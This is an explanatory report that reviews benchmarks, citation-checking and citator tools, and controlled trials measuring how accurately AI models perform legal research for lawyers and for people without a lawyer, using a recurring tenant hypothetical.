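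The choice of questions can affect a score as much as the grading does. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks models on short legal reasoning tasks, and Claude Fable 5 led it on October 1 with 88.56%. The same model passed 49.52% of the questions on Legal Research Bench. The legal AI company Harvey and its partner Snorkel AI built a test from American case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, which reproduces Harvey's announcement. Anderson (2026), in *Harvey AI Launches BigLaw Bench Research to Test Legal AI Limits*, describes the aim as finding the point where AI stops being useful to lawyers. Such a test is good for measuring progress, but selecting problems this way guaranteed low scores at the start, so those scores do not show how often AI fails at ordinary research.

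Harvey has also published a broader set of legal work tasks, which the testing company Artificial Analysis grades on an all-or-nothing basis. The best model passed 14.2% of them at launch. The tasks come with their own files and end in a finished legal document, so this figure does not measure case-law research.

Legal Research Bench also uses an AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to decide whether an answer meets each requirement. Drozdov and colleagues checked it against three attorneys on 341 requirements. It agreed with the majority of the attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. On whole answers, it matched the majority in 39 of 45 cases. The grader did about as well as a human would, but 45 answers is a small sample, and a grader that does well on answers from early 2026 could miss subtler errors in later ones. The standard itself is also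 uncertain, because if experienced attorneys disagree about one requirement in six, even a perfect researcher would not score 100%.

### People without a lawyer

For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison for an AI tool is usually too little help or none, rather than a research attorney. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

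EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that Vals and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for such people. Legal aid experts wrote the 252 scenarios, which cover state law in six states, and the models could search the web and ask questions. The models met 78% to 87% of the requirements for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a suitable local service. Most offered a national directory, leaving users to work out which office covers their area. The best model met 76.37% of all requirements, below the 80% that Vals had set for a dependable first contact.

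An AI model played the person seeking help, and another AI system did the grading. A frightened tenant may describe her problem less clearly than a model imitating one, so real conversations could go worse. The scores also use partial credit, so they should be compared with the 85.4% above, not the 42.9%. By that comparison, AI explains the law to a layperson about as reliably as it answers a lawyer's question.

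Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026) covers immigration law, a field in which many people have no lawyer. On October 28, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 75.44% on 262 questions. The same model fully passed four of the 11 immigration questions on Legal Research Bench.

### Outside the United States

Models may do worse where less of the law is online or in English. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were the right ones.

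The 0.45 measures how closely an answer's content matches an expert's, not the share of answers that were right. A correct answer with different details loses points. The models also had no internet access, and some questions depended on rulings too recent for their training or on documents they had not received. The result is closest to Opus 4.8's performance without tools, and a model with a good Colombian database would surely do better. The contrast between the two kinds of question still shows that recognising the right answer among four is much easier than producing it, so high marks on multiple-choice law exams are weak evidence of how well a model can do research.

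Models seem to recall precedents less reliably than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models from 2024 and 2025 write essays without a legal database. A law graduate checked every reference and found that 66.9% of those to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. The models are old enough that these rates are out of date, but the difference makes sense because a much-cited article of the civil code appears in training data far more often than any single judgment.

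The company Scale AI and a Singaporean government agency tested whether 19 models could identify missing information as well as apply the law, using 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law (Sehwag 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). None of the studies above measured whether a model can identify a missing fact, such as whether Ortega's staircase is shared.

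Asking several chatbots and taking the majority answer may not be more accurate than asking one. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which is worse than Gemini alone. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which limits how many errors a vote can correct.

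## Tests of checking citations and whether a case is still good law

Suppose Ortega's lawyer has an AI system draft her brief and then wants to know whether it is safe to file. She has to ask four questions about every citation, and they usually get harder in this order:

1. Does the case exist?
2. Is the quotation exact?
3. Does the case support the claim?
4. Is that point still good law?

A database lookup can usually confirm that a case exists, and a word-for-word search of the opinion can usually confirm a quotation. To check whether the case supports the point it is cited for, someone has to read the opinion and work out what the court settled. Checking whether the case is still good law also requires reading later opinions, and the one that changed the law may never mention the case. Taranukhin and Shwartz include both support and current authority in what they call legal warrant. If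 the draft accurately quotes *Pruitt* for the rule that a landlord need not clear natural ice, it passes the first three checks, but *Sorrel* may have ended the rule.

### How accurate the citators are

The earliest volumes of Shepard's date from the 1870s, according to TechBuzz (2026). Lawyers have long relied on publishers' editors to tell them whether a case is still good law. A fair test of an AI checker compares it with these editors' work, which is less reliable than many lawyers assume.

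Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the main study in 2018. Filevine, a software company that now sells a rival citator, quotes it at length in its *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). Hellyer took 73 decisions that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984 and collected 357 later citations of them that at least one of three citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) had labelled negative. He then read the later opinions and judged the treatment himself. All three citators labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 (15%), and they assigned the same type of negative treatment in 40.

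Hellyer calculated failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite (reported in Legal Tech Monitor, 2026). A failure could mean that the citator left out a negative citation, labelled it harmless, or called it negative but described it wrongly.

These rates combine minor and serious mistakes. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) notes that the omissions involved unpublished decisions, which may matter less to lawyers, and that the citators' greatest weakness was interpreting what a later court had done. The US Supreme Court had overruled four cases in the sample. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the four, and one citator mislabelled three. Such a mistake can also spread to the labels on other citations.

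The publishers saw the results before publication and disputed some of them. Hellyer replied that for almost 90% of the negative labels, at least one citator contradicted another, so the disagreement did not depend on his own reading. His sample could overstate the citators' accuracy, because it excluded any negative citation that all three had missed. But the sample covers only one month of one court's decisions, and the publishers have had eight years to improve their citators.

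*The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) tested whether citators find the relevant later cases. Mart compared the later cases that Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's listed for matching headnotes from 90 important cases. Only about a third of the results overlapped. Of Shepard's results, 42% were relevant and missing from KeyCite, while 31% of KeyCite's results were relevant and missing from Shepard's. Mart attributed these lists to competing algorithms, not to editors, and recommended using more than one source.

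Two lists can have a low overlap even when one contains nearly everything on the other. John Rizner, who leads Filevine's citator project, looked up one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, and found 28 negative treatments in reported opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis. He put the overlap at about 41%. That figure fits 12 shared opinions out of 29 different ones, which would mean Westlaw had all but one of the opinions on Lexis.

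The publishers also differ in how many cases they mark. LexisNexis compared the two services on 1,000 cases and found that Shepard's attached some signal to 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. On the most important measure, identifying cases that were no longer good law, the two had similar rates, though they may not have flagged the same cases.

### Lookups and exact quotations

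Verma (2026) concludes in *Is this Citation on Point?* that database lookup largely solves the problem of invented cases. This is more true for a lawyer with Westlaw than for a tenant with a free database. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appellate briefs in which they had planted errors. The portion used for testing also contained 132 correct citations that a lookup on CourtListener, a free database, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it often looked elsewhere before deciding.

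Many of the missing cases are probably obscure, since CourtListener holds nearly all published precedent. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where one free database, CanLII, covers every court and is generally complete from 2001. That coverage explains the assumption in one Canadian ruling that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Differences in citation style can also cause false alarms. When a reviewer for LawSites (2025) tried CiteCheck AI, the tool marked a real case as invalid because the brief abbreviated "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database spelled it out. The software scored the two names as 71.7% similar. The reviewer did not mind, preferring a cautious tool that flags such inconsistencies.

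Software can check a quotation by comparing its words with the opinion, allowing for brackets and ellipses. Liu and colleagues tested a harder method, in which an AI agent had to find the opinion and notice that one or two words had been replaced with synonyms. With GPT-5, the agent caught 95.2% of these misquotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

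Filevine describes a federal case in Michigan in which a lawyer quoted a statute's time limit as running from the "first occurrence" of a violation. The word "first" does not appear in the statute, but the lawyer relied on it to argue that two years of claims came too late. An ordinary text comparison would have quickly caught the added word.

### Whether the opinion supports the claim

Verma tested whether models detect that a real source does not support the sentence citing it. He took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, then altered some by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Each model received the sentence and the cited text, limited to the cited page or page range if the citation gave one, and had to determine whether the text supported the sentence. The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of substitutions from an unrelated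 document, but only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in citations from court opinions and 52% to 83% in those from briefs.

In one example, a court had quoted a ruling about a casino company for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364, which was correct, to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that does not appear there. It gave this kind of assurance for about two thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who reads the model's explanation instead of the page would therefore trust a bad citation more than if she had not used the checker.

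A wrong page number is a milder fault than a false claim, because the case may well support the sentence on another page. Some of the altered citations may have remained correct by chance, since three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. The test is still informative because it separates text that supports the claim from text that is only on the right subject. Ortega's lawyer has to make the same distinction in *Hale*, where many pages concern shared hallways but she needs one that supports a duty covering every shared part of a building.

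Models do better when given the whole opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used 85 decisions of New York's highest court to create 3,396 short claims, modelled on the explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. A quarter of the claims were supported by the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something it did not contain. Six of the seven models classified at least 90% of the claims correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%.

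The most dangerous mistake is to accept a claim that the decision does not support. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5% of the unsupported claims, and Llama 3.3, the weakest model, accepted 19.2%. Across all the models, the rate was 4.3% for claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% for claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. A single sentence can show that a decision contradicts a claim, but a reader has to read the whole opinion to be sure that nothing in it supports the claim.

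Some of these mistakes would do little harm. One decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, and the claim described it as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section does cover that offense, but the description isn't in the decision, so the researchers counted accepting the claim as an error. Confusing a majority opinion with a dissent is more serious. When Demir and Canbaz attributed the majority's holding to the dissent, or the reverse, the models caught the change 86% of the time on average. A missed change could present a rejected argument, like the one in *Sorrel*, as the court's own view.

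The 97% may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the real examples they based the claims on. They suggest that several models could check each other by majority vote, since all seven failed on only eight claims. But at least four models failed on 158 claims, so a vote could be wrong on up to 4.7% of the set, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

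In practice, a checker also has to find the opinion. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 do this too, it caught 83.2% of the misrepresented cases. It caught 84.4% of errors of all types, but only 40.8% of the errors it flagged were real. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of those it flagged were real.

### Whether later courts have undone it

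To replace a citator, a model would at least have to identify the cases that a court expressly overrules. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this with 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a majority of the Court had expressly overruled the earlier decision. The researchers gave five models the full text of the later opinion and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered completely and correctly for 73.3% of the opinions and GPT-5 for 71.2%.

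Some wrong answers were partly right. In *Payne v. Tennessee*, for example, the Court overruled two decisions and a model named only one. Other answers named a case that the opinion merely discussed, and a few named cases it did not mention. Older opinions were harder. GPT-5 was right on 82% of opinions from 1954 onwards but only 35% of those from before 1882, although there were just 17 of these.

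The researchers also asked the models directly whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 75.4% of the pairs and wrongly answered no for 55 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on only 42.4%, but when it failed it mostly answered "unknown", which is safer because it prompts the lawyer to check the opinion. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, both models answered no every time. This is weak evidence of understanding, because a model inclined to say no would also get a perfect score. The study contains no pairs in which a later court discussed a precedent and left it standing, so it doesn't measure how often a model would report an overruling that never happened.

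Most negative treatment is less drastic than overruling. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz used 239 of Hellyer's citations to test whether four models could name the treatment. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly among five broad classes 79.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini did best with the citators' finer labels, such as "criticized" and "questioned", at 67.7%.

A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239. On the finer labels, always answering "distinguished" would score about 55%. The models scored roughly 13 or 14 points higher than these fixed guesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of 30 in the class that matters most, where a later court had overruled or reversed the decision or recognised that another court had done so.

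Because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, Demir and Canbaz rank the classes from 1, for a neutral citation, to 5, for a decision that has lost its authority, and measure how far each answer is from the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.39. This measure improves on plain accuracy, but an average can still hide serious errors. A model that answered 90 out of 100 questions correctly, but labelled the other ten decisions neutral when they had lost their authority, would be off by an average of 0.40.

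One of the models' errors came from misunderstanding a court's purpose. The court had rejected a party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, but the model concluded that the court had limited *Kail* itself.

GPT-5-mini's error rate of 32.3% is close to Hellyer's 33% for Shepard's, but the model had an easier task. It was given each pair of cases, while a citator has to find the later opinion among millions. *Validate Your Authority* describes what the models read both as the whole opinion and as the paragraphs that discuss the precedent. If they read only the paragraphs, their task was easier still. The data include just ten neutral citations, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised half, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle ordinary citations, most of which are harmless.

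Both tests used models from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Neither test includes a silent conflict, because Zhang and colleagues required an express overruling, and Demir and Canbaz started from opinions that cited the precedent. A model could therefore get full marks on both tests and still fail to connect *Sorrel* with *Pruitt*.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a search system that leaves out case law, partly because its designers regarded the automatic detection of overturned cases as an unsolved research problem. CourtListener, the obvious free source, doesn't show whether a case is still good law. If the 7.8% reversal rate cited in the paper applied independently to each of ten search results, 56% of searches would return at least one reversed decision.

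Searching the office's old briefs instead reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The collection goes back 25 years, and a brief from 2005 may rest on a case that a court overturned in 2015. The alerts in the office's internal documents help only if somebody keeps writing them.

### A citator that starts from a passage

Filevine's citator, part of a research product the company announced in June 2026, is meant to find silent conflicts. The lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion instead of looking up the whole case. One search follows the citations to and from the case, and a second looks for opinions with similar reasoning, whether or not they cite it. Language models compare the most promising results with the passage and write a report that describes each conflict and rates how serious it is. TechBuzz reports that one analysis can take tens of thousands of calls to a language model.

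In a published demonstration, the software checked *Brinkerhoff v. Salt Lake City*, a 1962 decision, and flagged another Utah case as conflicting with it, although that case never cites *Brinkerhoff*. If Ortega's lawyer highlighted the sentence in *Pruitt* about natural ice, the second search could find *Sorrel* in the same way. It could also find *Denby*, which conflicts with *Pruitt* just as clearly but cannot affect *Pruitt*'s authority because it comes from another state. Somebody still has to decide how a conflict affects the precedent.

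Checking only a highlighted passage creates a new risk, because a lawyer might not learn that a court had reversed the decision on a different issue. Rizner confirmed to Legal Tech Monitor that this could happen. Filevine's chief executive, Ryan Anderson, thought that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but said the company had not tested this. The collection also lacks statutes, so a lawyer would have to check separately whether a legislature had changed the rule.

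Filevine's early results are impressive but come from its own small tests. It reported finding about 94% of ordinary overrulings on which Westlaw and Lexis agreed. Filevine (2026) reported that its tool found all 14 silent conflicts in a test set, while KeyCite and Shepard's found none. Fourteen successes in a row are compatible with a true detection rate of only about 80%. This result also doesn't measure false alarms, which are the main danger of searching by similarity because many opinions discuss similar points without undermining each other.

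In its early studies, Filevine found its examples by looking for opinions in which a court stated that one earlier decision had overruled another. If the software could read those opinions, it may have found the answer there. The older citators label this situation "overruling recognized by", so they might still warn a lawyer even if they never listed the silent decision itself. The hardest silent conflicts are those, like *Sorrel* and *Pruitt*, that no court has yet identified.

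The lack of a warning proves little in any of these products. Paxton, which also sells an AI citator, tells users that the lack of a warning badge does not confirm that a case is good law.

Filevine also tested its separate tool for checking briefs. Filevine started with 1,314 matters in which judges had identified possible AI errors, kept the federal ones in which a lawyer had filed the document, and could obtain full records for 68 of those. These filings contained 2,073 citations. The tool verified 61.8% of them and flagged the other 38.2% for a lawyer's attention, including 174 (8.4% of all citations) that it rated as severe errors. It flagged something in every filing, and Filevine reports that it caught the bad citations the judges had named.

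A sample of known bad briefs cannot show how the tool would treat a good one. The tool flagged something in all 68 filings, but a program that flagged 38% of citations at random would almost certainly flag at least one in any brief with 30 citations. The tool raised about twelve flags per filing, and fewer than three were severe. The rest may have identified real problems or wasted a lawyer's time. The sample also can't show how many errors the tool missed, because the judges had not listed every error in each filing. Filevine acknowledges that it measured neither the rate of false alarms nor the rate of missed errors. To measure both, it would need a mixture of good and bad briefs in which lawyers had already checked every citation by hand.

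Judges had singled out these filings because something was wrong with them, so the 38.2% is also not an estimate of how often lawyers' citations are wrong.

### The arithmetic of a brief with 40 citations

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with an error. If a brief has 40 citations and each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about one brief in three would contain at least one error. At 95% per citation, only about 13% of briefs would be error-free. For 95% of briefs to be error-free, each citation would need about a 99.87% chance of being right.

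Errors are not independent, because a lawyer who accepts one citation from a chatbot without checking it has probably accepted others. There may therefore be more briefs with no errors, and more with several, than this calculation suggests.

Now suppose that two of the 40 citations are bad. That is plausible for an unchecked draft, since Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, a ChatGPT model from late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, or between two and three in 40. A checker that catches 90% of bad citations and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will raise, on average, 1.8 true alarms and 3.8 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

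The table shows the same calculation with Verma's results for wrong page numbers in briefs. "Stricter" means that he also told the model to check that the cited page itself supports the claim and contains any quoted words.

| Checker | True alarms (2 bad citations) | False alarms (38 good citations) | Chance of catching both bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
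| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter | 1.5 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 4.5 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter | 1.8 | 7.2 | 80% |

With stricter instructions, every model Verma tested caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. For Claude Opus 4.6, the extra errors caught were worth the extra false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only a few more errors and raised many more false alarms. Both models would do much better at catching citations to the wrong case.

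False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when errors are rare. If a careful lawyer files ten such briefs with only one bad citation among the 400, the checker in the invented example will raise about 40 false alarms and at most one true one, and she may well stop reading them. About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' data contained an error, which is a reason to expect more false alarms per true one in ordinary work than they found.

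A false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed error. If opening a case and reading the cited page takes five minutes, checking the 5.6 alarms in the invented example takes 28 minutes, while checking all 40 citations takes three hours and twenty minutes. But if the lawyer reads only the flagged cases, she will still file at least one of the two bad citations about 19% of the time. Reading all 40 saves no time, but the checker may catch something she overlooks. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed.

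## Experiments with lawyers and lay people using AI

Ortega's lawyer may ignore a correct warning or believe a wrong answer, and a test that scores only the software cannot detect either mistake. Neither could the Vals comparison with lawyers, because its lawyers were not allowed to use generative AI. To find out how people and tools perform together, researchers have to give the tool to some people, withhold it from others and compare their work.

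*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

### Two tools and six assignments

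A second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), found larger gains in quality. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that plans its answer before writing it, and Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher vLex. The first version of the study, from 2025, reported on 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. According to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, the journal version reported on 137.

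Working lawyers helped the researchers develop six assignments, including an email to a client, a legal memo and the analysis of a complaint. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, arranged at random. This design kept a few very good students from making one tool look better than it was.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports these differences from working without AI:

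| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six assignments | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in the students' work | 11 | 3 |

Both tools mainly made the work clearer, better organised and more professional. With o1-preview, students also analysed the law in more depth on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, with a clear improvement only when students used o1-preview to analyse a complaint the researchers had given them. A well-organised paragraph that relies on *Pruitt* and ignores *Sorrel* could therefore score higher on several of these measures without being any safer to file.

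The 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports about as many hallucinations from students who used no AI as from students using Vincent, but vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) says Vincent users had fewer. If all 127 students finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview amount to one for every 23 pieces, and the 3 with Vincent to one for every 85. With counts this small, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time if the two tools had the same error rate and each error were independent.

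The trial's most quoted results are productivity gains of up to 140% with o1-preview and 115% with Vincent. These are hard to reconcile with the table, since a student whose work is 28% better and takes 28% less time produces 78% more quality per hour (1.28 ÷ 0.72 = 1.78). The researchers may have averaged each student's own ratio, in which case a few very fast papers could have raised the result. The separate figures for quality and time are safer to quote.

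Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

### What students keep when the AI is gone

A student who hands the reading to a machine may finish sooner and understand less. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at Minnesota, including Schwarcz, tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), a trial with about 100 law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the paper, describes four tasks about restrictions attached to personal property, as opposed to land:

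1. In 75 minutes, students read five supplied sources and wrote a memo explaining the legal rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI.
2. In ten minutes, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. In 60 minutes, everyone applied the rule to a new client's facts. They could consult their own first memo but not AI.
4. In 20 minutes, everyone revised the second memo with Gemini.

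On the first task, the AI group worked faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. These students did not then understand the law less well, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. The AI group also wrote better memos on the third task, although nobody had AI for it.

Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. But the students could consult their first memos during the third task, and the AI group's memos were better, which might explain the group's whole advantage. The multiple-choice test measures what they had learned more directly, though six questions can detect only a large difference. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports the more cautious conclusion that AI neither harmed nor promoted independent reasoning.

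In the last task, weak memos tended to improve, while some strong ones got worse. AI may have caused the decline, which would be a reason for lawyers to keep it away from good drafts. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and the short time limit may also have affected the revisions. Chance may have contributed too, because a memo with an unusually high mark often owes part of it to luck and will tend to score lower the next time. The trial had no group that revised without AI, so its results cannot separate these causes.

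The researchers gave the students all five sources, so the students did not have to find any law. This is like giving Ortega's lawyer *Hale*, *Pruitt*, *Denby* and *Sorrel* and asking her how they fit together. The trial is good evidence that AI helps with that part of the work, but it cannot show whether someone searching with AI would have found *Sorrel*.

### What law professors prefer

Experienced lawyers also think well of AI answers when they do not know who wrote them. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 16 American contract law professors who taught from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could retrieve passages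 from the casebook, each answered all 40. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could also flag any answer as harmful to learning.

The sixteen professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time, and each of them preferred AI answers more often than not. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The best professor did about as well as the AI systems, while another had almost 40% of their answers flagged.

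The experiment's rules favoured the AI systems, because Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research. Longer answers also tended to win, although length and style together explained only part of the AI systems' lead. The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student, and nobody separately checked the answers for accuracy.

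The researchers told the models to write answers about as long as the professors' sample answers, which were typically 50 to 108 words. That is enough for a rule and an exception, so a good answer could tell Ortega that landlords must usually take care of shared areas and that courts disagree about natural ice. Her lawyer would still need to know what the courts of her state have decided, which cases to cite, and whether *Pruitt* is still good law after *Sorrel*.

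Access to the casebook did not help with these questions. Even when the casebook contained the answer, the professors preferred NotebookLM's response to plain Gemini's only 42% of the time. But on Legal Research Bench, OpenAI's legal index and instructions added about 15 points. A model can apparently answer a first-year contracts question from memory, but case-law research depends much more on looking things up.

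Salinas and colleagues later used another AI model to rank newer systems, after checking that its choices matched those of the professors. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system ranked above the professors' average. This suggests that newer models would still outperform the professors, but the evidence covers only the same short questions.

Hiding the author matters because lawyers read a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) examined how lawyers and law students judged a short and a wordy version of an acknowledgement of debt, labelled as written by either a human or an AI system. The study suggests that lawyers see a wordy document as eloquent if they think a human wrote it, but as uncertain if they think a machine did. None of the participants' negative comments concerned the document's legal requirements or consequences.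 A reviewer who reacts to the label this way may distrust AI and still miss a legal error.

### Advice for people without a lawyer

Lay people who ask a chatbot for legal advice usually lack the knowledge that helps a law professor recognise a bad answer. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They wrote 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, inspired by questions on Reddit, and had ChatGPT and a specialist lawyer each answer every problem. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on them.

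| What participants knew | AI advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Author hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Author hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Author named, first experiment (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When participants did not know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the AI advice. The difference was small, about half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second, but neither is likely to be due to chance. Participants who knew the author were about equally willing to act on either kind of advice. Telling people that AI had written an answer did not make them less willing to act on it, which suggests that labels may be a weak safeguard.

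In the third experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which texts came from a lawyer. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments do not show that people were wrong to favour ChatGPT. But one of the published examples depends on a precedent. A landlord had told a tenant that a dog was fine, then threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT replied that the spoken permission might have changed the agreement if the tenant could prove it, and named two statutes. The lawyer warned that the lease might contain a clause allowing only written changes, and that the UK Supreme Court had upheld such clauses in *Rock Advertising*. ChatGPT cited no cases, so a tenant who read only its answer would not have known to check the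 lease for a clause of this kind.

In another example, a man asked about his father's ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted the name and described what section 5 of that law prohibited. The lawyer suspected that the ticket referred to a different statute, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader could easily find ChatGPT's answer more reassuring, because it doesn't suggest that the man named the wrong law.

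The reason people favoured the AI advice is still uncertain. It was shorter on average than the lawyers' advice, at 124 words against 170, but its language scored as harder on a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. The three lawyers also had to summarise their advice briefly, which they seldom do for clients. In all the ratings, people said what they would do about somebody else's problem, and a person facing eviction might be more careful or more desperate.

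Lay readers can't judge whether an answer is correct by how well it seems to fit their question. When models answered questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's relevance and its correctness (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Of the legal provisions that the models cited, 45.2% were the wrong ones but only 1.6% did not exist, so a reader who checked only whether each provision existed would miss most of the wrong citations.

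When Schneiders and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They doubt that such notices are enough, since people rarely read the terms and conditions of online services. They suggest short training sessions instead, because similar training has helped people distinguish true headlines from false ones. Nobody in their experiments received a warning about a particular answer or had a link to open, so the results don't show whether either would lead people to check the law.

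### Whether human review catches the errors

Manrique and colleagues conclude that experts should verify AI answers about Colombian law, but the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues suggests that review can miss errors. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview were in students' finished work, so each had got past someone with legal training. The count excludes errors that the students noticed and removed, so it cannot show what share of errors review catches. Students also have less to lose than a lawyer who signs a brief.

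Reviewers probably do best in a field they know. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in an essay, rather than from a trial, that lawyers often struggle to understand AI answers to complex or unfamiliar questions well enough to evaluate them, and that junior lawyers struggle most. Midwest Frontier AI goes further and advises that a person reviewing AI output should not be learning anything new from it. Taken literally, this would rule out a good deal of research. Ortega's lawyer, for example, is searching because she does not know the answer.

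Even if she is not an expert on icy staircases, she can still open the cases and see that a quotation is missing from *Hale*, or that a paragraph in *Sorrel* only describes the losing side's argument. But to find a case that the memo left out, she needs a citator or a second search, which is closer to redoing the research than to reviewing it.

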